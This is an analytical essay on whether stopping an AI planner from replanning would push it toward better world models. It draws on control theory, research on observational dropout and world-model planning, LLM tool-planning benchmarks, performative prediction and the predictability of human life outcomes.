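For decades, people cited a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, to argue that control requires a model. In the paper, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the outcome depends on both the state and the response. A good regulator makes outcomes as predictable as possible by minimising their entropy. Conant and Ashby proved, under several strong assumptions, that the simplest good regulator always gives the same response to the same state.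 They called this rule a model of the system because it matches each state to a response.

That is a very thin sense of "model". In Touchette and Lloyd's two-state example, the best controller leaves a 0 alone and flips a 1. This rule counts as a model under Conant and Ashby's definition, but it can't be used to predict what the system would do if left alone. If the controller also has a "set to 0" action, it can take that action in every state and still satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues criticize the good regulator theorem on these grounds and deny that a fixed response rule is meaningful evidence of a model. Nayebi connects this weakness to myopic agents, because a constant response can be enough for immediate control but fails when a task requires coordinating several steps.

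The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976, is narrower and more informative. It applies to a controller that must completely eliminate an error despite a lasting disturbance, even if the system's properties change slightly. Such a controller's feedback loop must contain something that can generate the same pattern as the disturbance.

The one-number system from earlier makes this concrete if we replace the noise with a constant push d, such as a steady headwind:

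x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + d

A controller that has the exact value of a can apply u = −a·x. This cancels the current error, but the push d is added again at every step, so x settles at d. If the controller also keeps a running total z, adds a quarter of x to it at each step, and applies u = −a·x − z, then x settles at zero instead. The total grows while x is positive and shrinks while x is negative, so the system can settle only when x is zero, at which point z equals d.

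The controller learned the size of the push from feedback, but it needed the right form beforehand. Because the push is constant, that form is a stored number that stays constant when there is no error. For traffic that rises and falls every day, the controller would need a component that can oscillate with a period of one day, and feedback would supply the strength and timing of the peak.

To cancel the same push, an open-loop planner has to know both the push's form and its size before it starts. In this example, the only extra knowledge it needs because of the ban on replanning is the number d. But it needs this only if people insist on removing the error completely. If they can tolerate an error of d, the controller needs no internal model of the push.

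### Depth and breadth

A planner that can't replan needs accurate predictions along a single path, including its far end, where they depend on everything that came before. An agent that can replan can manage with passable predictions at each point, but it needs them for every situation it might reach.

The agent in Richens and colleagues' proof shows how crude those predictions can be. It finds its way by trial and error, and for each state other than its destination, it knows one action with some chance of taking it closer. In a world with 20 states, knowing 19 such actions is enough for the agent to reach its destination eventually, even if each action usually fails. But if it doesn't know one for some state, it may get stuck there for good.

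Suppose a plan has 40 steps and each works 80 per cent of the time. A fixed plan that needs every step to work will succeed about once in 7,500 attempts. An agent that can repeat failed steps, and has time for 60 step attempts in all, will finish more than 99 per cent of the time. This assumes that every failure leaves the agent somewhere it knows how to continue from.

Machine learning has a common example of what happens when that assumption is false. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes agents that learn by copying demonstrations. Such an agent observes the world at every step, but it has practised only in the situations its demonstrators got into. A small mistake takes it somewhere the demonstrations cover poorly, where feedback is of limited use because the agent hasn't learned how to respond to it. Another mistake is then more likely, and the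 errors compound over a long task.

Zhu also calls a summary of the agent's experience "control-sufficient" if it keeps everything the agent needs for the best decisions, even if it discards the rest. A courier program, for example, can discard the colour of every shop front on its route. Predictive accuracy alone is a poor guide to a summary's usefulness. Zhu's extreme example is a summary that reduces every situation to the same constant, which makes the next summary perfectly predictable but is useless for choosing an action. A planner's model may thus be broad but contain little detail about most of the places it covers.

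The contrast is less sharp when a planner has to choose among many possible plans. To reject the route along the canal, the depot's planner needs some idea of what would happen there, even though the van will never go that way. Chance reduces the contrast further, because a fixed list of actions can lead to many possible futures when each step can turn out in several ways. The planner has to weigh all of them, even though the actions will be the same in each.

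The variety of jobs matters even more. A program that plans the same forty stops every Tuesday could manage with very detailed knowledge of one route and no knowledge of the next town. A company that sells delivery plans to every courier in the country needs to know something about every street, whether or not drivers can call back for a new route. A general-purpose planner needs broad knowledge because people give it a wide range of goals, and forbidding it to replan means that its knowledge must also be deeper. Only a specialised planner could need less breadth as a result of giving up replanning.

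Agents that have to cope with a changing world also need to know what causes what. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with Richens and Everitt's earlier result that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. This is strictly more than an agent needs to pursue new goals in an unchanging world. Suppose the ring road and the high street always jam at the same time. On an ordinary day, the program needs only that fact. If the police clear the ring road, it also needs to know whether traffic from the ring road was causing the jam on the high street. A planner that had to hand over a fixed route on Monday would need the same causal knowledge to do equally well, and would also have to foresee that the police would clear the road.

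Richens and colleagues accept that much of the real world is too open and unpredictable for anyone to model well in advance. They conclude that agents will need to learn some things while they act, at whatever speed the world responds. A blind handover rules this out, so for long tasks it would restrict planners to the parts of the world that somebody has already learned to predict.

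## Do systems denied observations learn or use better models?

A planner that needs better predictions won't necessarily make them, because a ban on replanning doesn't change its software. The ban can still improve prediction through the planner's training, the computation it spends on each plan, or its developers' response to the lost performance.

### Training, computation and developers

Suppose the courier firm trains its program on thousands of simulated rounds, adjusting it after each one to deliver more parcels on time. If the simulated van has to keep to its printed list, programs that predict traffic jams will score better than programs that don't. Training will then favour prediction, even if nobody set out to build a traffic model. But if the firm buys a finished program and only cuts off its live updates, the ban doesn't change what the program has learned about traffic.

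Training also requires feedback on how each plan turned out. The strictest form of blind handover withholds this feedback, so the program can't improve from real deliveries. It could learn to predict more only from simulations or existing records.

A finished program can still make more use of its model, which may improve its plans without changing the model. For example, it could simulate each route a thousand times instead of once, or simulate to the end of the day instead of just the next hour.

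When deliveries get worse, the firm's programmers may also buy traffic data or train a larger model, but probably only if they expect a better model to reverse the decline.

This matters for Premise 4, the claim that better models are dangerous. Training under the ban and new investment can both create a new ability, while extra simulation uses one that the planner already had and would have kept if free to replan.

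### Agents that see only some of the frames

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, tested the effect of hiding observations from an agent during training, a method called observational dropout. The agent has a small neural network called the policy, which chooses each action, and another called the model, which takes the previous observation and action and produces a stand-in for the next observation. At every time step, the policy receives the true observation with probability p, the "peek probability", and otherwise receives the stand-in. It can't tell which it has received. When several observations in a row are hidden, the model works from its own earlier output, so its errors compound until the next true observation.

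Developers usually train a world model by comparing its predictions with what happened. Freeman and colleagues trained the model and the policy only to raise the agent's score on its task, so the model would learn to predict only if prediction helped the policy.

The main task was the cart-pole swing-up, a standard problem in which an agent moves a cart back and forth to swing a hinged pole upright and then keep it balanced. The agent must add energy to raise the pole and remove energy near the top. Agents that saw a tenth of the frames could still do this. Agents that saw one frame in 20 on average succeeded about half the time.

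Freeman and colleagues tested what the models had learned by training a new policy entirely inside each one, then trying that policy on the original task. They repeated the experiment ten times at each peek probability. The best models came from agents that had seen only about 3 to 5 per cent of the frames. Policies trained inside those models could swing the pole up and hold it there briefly. Models from agents that had seen most of the frames were useless for training policies.

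So hiding observations during training did produce a predictive model without anyone asking for one, as the objection to the ban requires. But part of the contrast follows from the design, because the model's output reaches the policy only on hidden frames. If no frames are hidden, that output can't affect the score, so training doesn't select for a better model. An agent that sees every frame might still hold predictive information in its policy, where Richens and colleagues' theorem locates it for agents with distant goals, but this experiment wouldn't have detected it.

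The models were also rather poor. In one, the pole came to rest at a slant, and a policy trained there held the real pole up for a while before it fell. Such models were good enough for the agents because balancing needs little prediction. Freeman and colleagues show this with a pole that starts nearly upright, so that a simple linear equation describes its motion. If you choose the numbers in that equation at random and design a controller to balance the imaginary pole it describes, the controller will often balance the real one too. The controller observes the pole at every step, so it can tolerate a badly wrong model, as the controller in the one-number system could. The agents in the swing-up task needed only an occasional true frame to keep the pole balanced, so their models learned mainly the harder part, getting the pole up.

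In two other tasks, the best models appeared when agents saw much more. In the first, the agent collects apples and avoids fires on a grid but sees only the squares around it. Accurate models were most likely when the peek probability was about 50 per cent. A typical model had learned what happens when the agent moves down or right but little about the other directions, which was enough for the task. The second was a car-racing game with a new random track each time. Agents could drive while seeing only 30 per cent of the frames, but the models with the most useful internal features came from agents that saw about 40 per cent. After a long run of hidden frames, one model predicted a bend that wasn't there.

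The cart-pole obeys fixed equations, and the agent's observations contain everything that determines its motion, so a good model can predict many steps ahead. The racing track is random, so no model can predict it beyond what is in view. The racing agents gained from a model that covered short gaps, but when they saw too little, they lost track of the road and their models got worse. A blind handover corresponds to a peek probability of zero after the first frame. In these experiments, the pressure to learn a model was strongest when agents saw some of the frames, and agents that saw almost none learned worse models than agents that saw a few.

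Freeman and colleagues also compared their cart-pole models with one of the same size trained to predict in the usual way. The models that emerged when frames were hidden could do better, but the advantage disappeared when the ordinary model was ten times as wide. A developer who wants a good world model can therefore train one directly, whether or not the finished planner is allowed to replan.

### Can simulation replace observation?

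If the ban on replanning starts only after training, the planner can compensate only by using its existing model more. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) used the same trained model throughout to measure how much this helps and how much feedback helps.

Their planner controls a simulated robot arm in sixteen tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. It receives a picture of the finished task and must make the scene match it. Its world model converts camera images into lists of numbers and predicts how each action will change them. At every step, the planner samples 100 sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and uses the best ten to guide the next round of sampling. After three rounds, it carries out the first action in the resulting plan.

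With feedback, the planner then looks at the result and plans again. Without feedback, it sees only the first image and afterwards treats its own predictions as observations. This is still open-loop control, even though the planner keeps recalculating. The table shows how often each version finished the task across 320 attempts.

| How far ahead the planner predicts | Sees only the first image | Sees the result of every step |
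|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps | 36% | 52% |

The planner that looked 30 steps ahead without feedback did better than the one that looked 5 steps ahead with it. In this case, extra simulation more than made up for the missing observations. It took six times as much computation and involved no further learning.

But feedback and prediction look more like complements here, whereas Premise 1 treats feedback as a substitute for prediction. Feedback raised the short-sighted planner's success rate by about 8 percentage points and the far-sighted planner's by about 16. If feedback were a substitute, it should have helped the short-sighted planner more. The contrast is weaker in proportional terms, since feedback multiplied success by about 1.35 for the short-sighted planner and 1.43 for the far-sighted one.

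The short-sighted planner predicts five steps, but the tasks take an expert between 16 and 53, so it usually can't find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It instead chooses the sequence whose predicted result looks most like the picture of the finished task. That can be a mistake when the arm has to make a detour, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping something. Feedback gives the planner the arm's current position but doesn't show that the detour is worthwhile.

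In the one-number system, any push towards zero was progress, and the outfielder could tell from the changing angle which way to run. Feedback could replace long-range prediction in both cases because each observation indicated the right correction. In the robot tasks, an observation alone often doesn't indicate the right correction, so Premise 1 needs the condition that it does.

Alrasheed and colleagues confirmed the point by replacing the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. The planner still looked five steps ahead and received feedback after every step. It succeeded 92 per cent of the time when its target was five steps away, but only 41 per cent when the target was twenty steps away. Perfect predictions and constant feedback did not make up for looking too few steps ahead. When the planner used the learned model and was given intermediate targets five steps apart,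 taken from an expert's demonstration, its success rate rose from 30 to 76 per cent.

Making the predictor 81 times as large improved its predictions but didn't extend the distance over which the five-step planner could choose good actions. A developer who responded to a ban by using the larger predictor would have gained nothing by that measure. Alrasheed and colleagues couldn't tell whether size matters when the planner looks all the way to the target, because every predictor did almost perfectly on that version of the test.

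They also trained predictors on their own output, so that each continued from a predicted state instead of a fresh observation. This resembles observational dropout, except that they still scored the predictor on its predictions. For one of the two image encoders they tested, doing this for five steps instead of one extended the useful range from five steps to ten. Continuing for up to twenty steps didn't extend it further, and the other encoder didn't benefit at all.

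More accurate predictions may still help once the planner looks far enough ahead. On eight of the tasks, when the target was twenty steps away and the planners predicted twenty steps ahead, the planner using the learned model succeeded 37 per cent of the time and the one using the perfect simulator 55 per cent. Part of that gap may come from the different ways the two planners measured distance to the target. If the rest comes from prediction errors, a developer would have a reason to improve the model, but only once the planner was running these longer simulations.

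The planner's existing model was good enough for short gaps between observations. In a further test, on four tasks similar to those in training, the planner had intermediate targets to follow but received new observations only at intervals. Its success rate stayed above 90 per cent with gaps of up to ten steps, but it failed when the gap reached 25. On these tasks, a planner that could replan on request every ten steps would therefore have had little need for a better model, but the existing model would have been inadequate for a longer plan handed over and carried out without new observations.

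### When replanning makes things worse

A planner can do better when it replans less, although the objection assumes that it loses something when it can't replan. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) tested such a planner on a simulated task, pushing a T-shaped block into a given position and angle. The planner used a learned world model to search through thousands of possible plans, each consisting of 25 actions in five groups of five. It succeeded in 34 per cent of 50 trials when it replanned after every group, and in 90 per cent when it carried out the whole plan before looking again.

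Bansal and colleagues' own controller behaved similarly, succeeding 52 per cent of the time when it replanned after every group and 88 per cent when it didn't. They traced the problem to its training, which had rewarded plans only for where the block would be at the end of the fifth group. If the block needed just one more group of pushes, a plan that finished at once and stayed there scored the same as one that took all five groups to arrive. The controller tended to choose slow plans, carry out the first group and then replan with a new deadline. It kept approaching the target without arriving, which they call "horizon-reset procrastination". Giving it four times as many actions didn't help.

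They then changed the training to reward the controller for arriving as soon as the goal allowed. With the same world model, its success rose to 94 per cent when it replanned after every group and stayed at 88 per cent when it carried out whole plans. That difference is three trials in 50, so it could be chance. But over eleven sets of trials the averages were 94.5 and 87.5 per cent, which suggests a small real benefit from replanning. Bansal and colleagues established the cause only for their own controller. The search planner, which went from 34 to 90 per cent, may have had the same problem, but they didn't test that separately.

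So a planner's performance with feedback doesn't always show how much it would lose without feedback. If it uses feedback badly, banning feedback could improve its performance without improving its model. Once its objective is right, feedback helps, as Premise 1 predicts, but on this task it helped so little that a developer might not pay for a better model to replace the feedback.

Robots that learn by imitating people often carry out a short "chunk" of actions before looking again, and many researchers report that this works better than choosing one action at a time. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) lists several competing explanations. One is that learning to produce several actions at once is harder, which gives the robot's network a better internal representation of the task. That would be a mild version of the training effect that the objection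 predicts. Other explanations don't require a better representation. For example, a demonstrator's successive actions belong together, and a robot that picks each one separately may combine actions that don't fit.

Goyal measured whether small errors grow or shrink after a robot makes them. In twelve simulated tasks, including lifting an object and hanging up a tool, Goyal slightly altered single actions at many points and tracked how far the robot strayed from the path it would otherwise have taken. The robot either replayed the rest of its actions without looking or replanned after every step. Goyal counted an error as growing or shrinking only if its rate of change would at least double or halve it over the steps measured and the direction was statistically clear. All other cases were left unresolved.

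When the robot acted without looking, errors grew over 24 steps in 3 to 31 per cent of cases, depending on the task and the source of the starting points. Errors shrank in at most 6 per cent of cases, and the rest were unresolved. When the robot replanned, many of the cases with growing errors became unresolved but very few showed shrinking errors, so feedback often stopped errors from growing rapidly without correcting them.

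In the one-number system, by contrast, even a crude correction shrank the error at every step. The robots probably differed because of how they learned. Most had copied expert demonstrations without special practice at recovering from mistakes, a weakness Zhu describes in agents trained this way. They also go straight from observations to actions, without comparing predicted outcomes as a planner would. Goyal therefore recommends deliberately training robots on disturbed situations. A developer could do that instead of improving a world model, but only if the robot is allowed to react.

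The measurements also give a rough idea of how fast errors grow in practice. Errors grew mostly in the first few steps and then levelled off, so the share that grew was much higher over 8 steps, at 40 to 85 per cent. In the tool-hanging task, which requires great precision, the median error in the experts' demonstrations grew by about 2.6 per cent per step and didn't quite double over 24 steps. At the worst 5 per cent of points, errors grew by at least 12 per cent per step, or about 15-fold in total. The example with a = 1.2 assumed growth of 20 per cent at every step, which would multiply an error 79-fold over 24 steps.

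An error that has stopped growing can still be large enough to ruin the task. But if the error grows mainly at a few points, a planner without feedback needs very accurate predictions only at those points. In robot tasks, these are probably the moments when parts touch or have to fit together.

### Language models that write the whole plan first

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well twelve language models released in 2024 and 2025 plan with and without feedback. The models had to decide which software tools to use, and in what order, to carry out a user's request. In one set of problems, they wrote the complete plan before seeing any results. In another, they saw a partly finished task, including what each tool had returned so far, and chose the next one to three actions. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct.

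| Model | Next actions, with results so far | Whole plan in advance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 60.2% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 19.5% |

All twelve models did worse when they had to write the whole plan, but missing feedback can't account for the entire gap, because a complete plan has more steps and one bad step can make it wrong. The same difficulty affects another of the benchmark's results, in which every model could still see the results of earlier actions but became less accurate as the number of actions it had to predict rose from one to two to three. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models are better at reacting to the latest result than at keeping several future actions consistent.

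Adding irrelevant tools to the list reduced accuracy more on whole plans than on next actions, at least among the strongest models. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points on whole plans and by about 7 on next actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 12 points and 1 point. A model that has to choose every tool in advance has more chances to pick a bad one, and it gets no results that could reveal the mistake.

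Extra computation helped most where feedback was missing. Sun and colleagues asked six models to criticize and revise their own answers, using a list of common planning errors. Accuracy on whole plans rose by 13 to 29 percentage points, while accuracy on next actions stayed the same or fell, in one case by 17 points. They suggest that a model that has just received new results may change a good decision to a worse one. The models didn't learn anything new by revising, though the people who wrote the list helped them. Without the list, accuracy on whole plans rose by at most 7 points, and for one model it fell.

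All twelve models had finished training before the test, so the benchmark can't show whether practice at planning without observations would improve a language model's picture of the world. It does give some indication of how much developers can achieve without a ban on replanning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, lost 38 percentage points when it had to write the whole plan in advance, while GPT-5, released the following year, lost 3. For tasks like these, a ban would add to an existing demand for better planning, and it would have less to add as models improve without it.

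## What must a planner predict when its plan depends on people?

People may reject a plan, misread it, carry it out badly or exploit it once they hear about it, whereas a drawer opens the same way whether or not it is part of a plan. This difference is the basis of Premise 3, that a plan involving people needs a better model of them. How much better the model must be depends on which of these reactions come too late for the planner to act on.

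Suppose a water company wants to build a reservoir in a valley above a town and asks a planner for a complete plan, from the first survey to the flooding of the valley. The company's directors and the town council must accept the plan before work starts. The ban on replanning adds little at this stage, because it takes effect only when execution starts, so the planner can offer a second plan if the council rejects the first. But support can also lapse during execution, for instance when an election brings in a new council, and the planner can't change the plan then.

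People also have to read the plan as the planner meant it. "Consult residents before the survey" might mean six public meetings to one manager and a leaflet to another. A manager who finds the instruction unclear can ask about it at the start, but one who confidently misreads it won't think to ask.

When a plan depends on people, the planner has to predict how well they will do their parts, including whether surveyors will fall behind or contractors will cut corners. The company's records of earlier projects help, because its staff have done similar work. Outsiders are harder to predict, since the planner may not know who they are. Farmers who hear about the reservoir may ask more for their land, and a village downstream may go to court.

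### Ten signatures

Suppose ten landowners have to sell, one after another, and a single refusal ends the project. The planner chooses an offer that it predicts each owner will accept, and it is right 90 per cent of the time. If the owners' answers are independent, the chance that all ten sign is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

Now let the planner make one more offer after each refusal.

| What happens after a refusal | Chance that one owner signs | Chance that all ten sign |
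|---|---|---|
| The project ends | 90% | 35% |
| A second offer works half the time | 95% | 60% |
| A second offer works 90% of the time | 99% | 90% |

The last row assumes that the second offer is as likely to work as the first, whatever the reason for the refusal. To match that row's result without second offers, the planner would have to cut its error rate for each owner from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

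That may be impossible. If one sale in twenty falls through because of an illness or divorce nobody could have foreseen, even the best fixed plan of this kind succeeds only 60 per cent of the time.

Both independence assumptions exaggerate the value of replanning. An owner who refuses because the price is too low may accept a higher one, but an owner who hates the water company will probably refuse again. The owners also talk to each other. In the extreme case, all ten sign if people in the valley trust the company, and all ten refuse if they don't. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they trust it, a fixed plan has a 90 per cent chance of success, and second offers add nothing. The planner then needs to know only whether the valley trusts the company, which is much less than it would need to know about ten separate people.

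### Predictions that change what people do

A planner can also be wrong about people because of what it has told them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In their example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes default even more likely, so the bank's original estimate was too low for the loan it made.

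In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority would change what it described (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*).

Suppose the reservoir plan includes a public forecast of how many households in the valley will accept compensation and move. Families don't want to be the last ones left, so a higher forecast persuades more of them to accept. If the forecast is zero, 30 per cent accept, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises acceptance by half a point. A forecast of 40 per cent would be wrong, because it would lead 50 per cent to accept. The only accurate forecast is 60 per cent, which leads 60 per cent to accept.

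Perdomo and colleagues call a predictive model *performatively stable* if no other model would better fit the outcomes that its own use brings about. Retraining it on those outcomes would leave it unchanged. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that there is a public forecast that stays correct after people react to it, as long as the outcome doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes.

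To find the stable forecast without feedback, the planner must know both numbers in the example, the 30 per cent and the half point, before it publishes anything. Old records of house sales can't supply the second number, because those sales took place before anyone had published a forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that people's reactions to a predictive model become visible only after the model is in use.

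A planner that gets feedback needs to know very little. Suppose the company builds reservoirs in a series of similar valleys, and in each one publishes the acceptance rate from the valley before. In the first valley, it publishes a forecast of 30 per cent. The acceptance rates are then 45 per cent, 52.5 per cent, 56.25 per cent and so on, with the gap to 60 per cent halving each time.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that in a model of this kind two rounds are enough to calculate the right forecast. Between the first valley and the second, the forecast rose by 15 points and the acceptance rate by 7.5, so each extra point of forecast raised acceptance by half a point. With this missing figure, the planner can calculate that the third valley should get a forecast of 60. Real acceptance rates vary by chance, so two valleys would give only a rough estimate, and Hardt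 notes that the calculation no longer works if people's reactions change over time. A planner that is not allowed to revise a plan could still use this method from one plan to the next, unless it worked under the strictest form of blind handover, which also hides the results of earlier plans.

Feedback doesn't always lead to a stable forecast. If each extra point in the forecast added more than one point to the acceptance rate, copying the last result would take the company further from the stable forecast every time. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if people's behaviour is not too sensitive to changes in the model and the penalty for errors meets certain conditions. They also give a case with no stable prediction, in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. This could happen if drivers all avoided a road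 when it was forecast to be busy and all took it when it was forecast to be clear. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0. The smallest possible error is one half, which comes from forecasting exactly one half. Neither feedback nor a perfect model of people can make a public forecast come true in this case, though the planner could keep its forecast private.

A stable prediction doesn't always have the smallest error. In another example from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with numbers added here, an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening if the forecast is 50 per cent, and every point above 50 raises that chance by a tenth of a point. The stable forecast is about 72.2 per cent. If the forecast is 75 per cent, the event happens only 72.5 per cent of the time. Yet the average squared error is slightly smaller, because the higher forecast makes the event a little less uncertain. Hardt and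 Mendler-Dünner call this steering, in contrast to learning. A planner can therefore improve its predictions by making people more predictable, without understanding them any better.

### Executors who repair the plan

An executor can often make up for a wrong prediction about a person, just as the van driver can find a way round a closed street. In the example of the ten signatures, suppose the company's agent can rescue nine out of ten failed signings, for instance by returning on Thursday if a landowner was away on the first visit. The plan's chance of success then rises from 35 to 90 per cent, as it did with the planner's second offers.

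The planner then has to predict the agent's behaviour as well, but this is usually easier than predicting the landowner's. It needs to know only that a competent agent will find some way to get the signature, unless later steps depend on how the agent does it. For example, the agent might win over a reluctant farmer by promising him access to the lake when the plan puts the pumping station on the same shore. The promise then interferes with a step that nobody will revise. The agent's common sense therefore saves the planner the most prediction when the plan's steps are fairly independent of each other.

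### People who adapt to a fixed plan

Fixing one side's behaviour makes a situation easier for both sides to predict. If a bus leaves at 8:10 every morning, full or empty, passengers can arrange their mornings around the timetable, and the bus company doesn't need to know when each of them finishes breakfast. If the driver instead waited for anyone who seemed likely to come, the passengers would have to guess when the bus would leave, and the driver would have to predict those guesses.

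Economists analyse this with the leader and follower game named after Heinrich von Stackelberg. The leader makes a choice it can't take back, and the follower sees it and does whatever is best for itself in response. Suppose two farms sell eggs at the same market, and the price of a box in pence is 120 minus the total number of boxes they bring. If each has to guess what the other will do, the stable outcome is 40 boxes each, at 40 pence, and each farm earns £16. Suppose instead that one farm announces it will bring 60 boxes and cannot change this. The other farm's best response is to bring 30. The price falls to 30 pence, so the leader earns £18 and the follower £9.

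The leader gains only because it can't revise its plan. Once the follower has settled on 30 boxes, the leader would earn more by switching to 45. A follower who expected this change would bring more than 30, and the leader would lose its advantage. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that, in bargaining generally, people can gain power over others by binding themselves, provided that the others can see the commitment and believe it. People who know that a planner can't replan have reason to believe it will stick to its plan.

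But the leader still has to know what the follower wants, what the follower can do, and whether the follower has understood that the plan is final. If the second farmer brings 40 boxes whatever happens, the price drops to 20 pence and the leader earns £12, less than it would have earned without committing. The bus company needs to know less, because its passengers want the same thing as it does. It has to know roughly how many people need to be in town by nine, and a mistake of a few dozen only means a crowded bus.

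People can also exploit a fixed plan. Once nine of ten farmers have sold their land for a dam, the last can ask for almost any price if he knows the company can't build it elsewhere. A company that could still choose another valley would be in a stronger position. In such cases, a ban on replanning gives the planner more to predict, because it has to work out in advance how each person might take advantage of its inability to respond.

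Perdomo and colleagues study a version of this problem in which a bank publishes a rule for approving loans. Applicants then change whatever the rule measures, such as how many credit lines they have open, without becoming any more likely to repay. The bank's best rule is the leader's choice in a Stackelberg game. To calculate it in advance, the bank has to know how much applicants value approval and how hard each change would be for them. It needs to know neither if it can retrain its rule on what applicants actually do. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining brings the bank close to the best rule, as long as applicants don't react too strongly. Feedback thus replaces a model of the applicants, as Premise 1 implies, even when they are trying to outwit the system.

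Planners can also ask people what they intend to do. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) proposes a system that plans the production of basic goods for every day of the coming year. Citizens report what they need, and factories report the inputs they would need to produce it. The system recalculates the plan every night from new reports, so Samothrakis describes it as open-loop planning with closed-loop execution. If replanning were forbidden, the planner could ask only once, at the start. Samothrakis also assumes that everybody involved has an interest in cooperating. That is plausible for people reporting how much rice they eat, but much less plausible for a farmer reporting the lowest price he would accept for his land.

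### Predicting what becomes of people

Whether a better model of people can replace the lost feedback depends on how predictable people are, and the evidence on predicting them several years ahead is discouraging. The usual reference point is a competition that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. In it, 160 teams used data from a long-running study of American families, covering children from birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes, such as a child's school grades at 15. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

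Researchers measure such predictions with a score called R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for everyone. The best score for grades was 0.19, which means the typical error was only 10 per cent smaller than it would be from guessing the average.

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. One boy, whom they call Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but got 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had been working in the basement, where he played video games. His mother noticed, told him "no more downstairs", and his grades recovered. No data from before he was ten could have revealed the problem, but his mother could see his results and fixed it without predicting anything.

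They divide prediction errors into two kinds. *Learning error* arises because the algorithm has too few cases to learn from, and data on more people would reduce it. *Irreducible error* arises because people who look identical in the data turn out differently. It is broader than what this report calls irreducible uncertainty, because it includes facts that somebody could have recorded but didn't. For example, one girl did much better than predicted, and the survey hadn't recorded that an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning. But the interviews didn't reveal any short list of questions that would have made the predictions much better.

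To test whether grades are unusually hard to predict, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, trying up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes were much more predictable, including the child's height at 0.62 and the household's income at 0.53. These change slowly or depend heavily on earlier values that the survey had recorded. A simple model with one input did nearly as well as the elaborate ones, with a median difference of 0.01.

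Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and didn't test newer ones, which might do better. In *LifeSentence*, for example, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-billion-parameter language model on life histories written as text, because they suspect that conventional methods lose information by ignoring the order of events. Childhood essays by a group of people born in Britain in 1958 also seem to hold information that surveys miss. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models reading those essays predicted cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. But both are fairly lasting characteristics, and a reservoir plan depends more on events like an owner's divorce, which no childhood essay could reveal.

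### Predicting how people will respond

People's immediate responses to a particular offer or policy may be easier to predict than longer-term outcomes. Lundberg and colleagues, though pessimistic about prediction in general, name very short horizons, such as a single day, as a likely exception.

The best recent evidence comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave language models the detailed plans that economists had registered before running trials, and asked the models to forecast the results. All the findings came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about trials from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a benchmark that used the average effect in the other papers. If half the people in a trial would have attended a clinic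 without the treatment, an error of 0.053 standard deviations is less than three percentage points of attendance.

The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75 and 83 per cent of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors. A planner that can't replan could use such estimates to identify the steps where it is most likely to misjudge people.

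Vivalt points out that trials with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. The participants also never saw the forecasts, so the forecasts couldn't influence them as a published reservoir plan would. The most important difference for the ten landowners is that the models forecast averages over groups. A vaccination campaign can rely on averages, because if 10,000 households independently have a 70 per cent chance of accepting an offer, between 69 and 71 per cent of them will almost certainly accept. But a plan that needs a particular landowner to agree still faces a 30 per cent chance of refusal at the same odds.

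Some researchers try to simulate those particular people by giving a language model information about a person, such as survey answers or writing, and asking it to respond as that person would. The result is usually called a *digital twin*. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether such twins fill in personality questionnaires as their originals did. In many cases the models' answers stayed close to what an average person would say. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits. The average error could still be low, because most people are fairly close to average on most traits. Such a twin is least useful to a planner for predicting unusual people, and the landowner who wrecks the plan is probably one of them.

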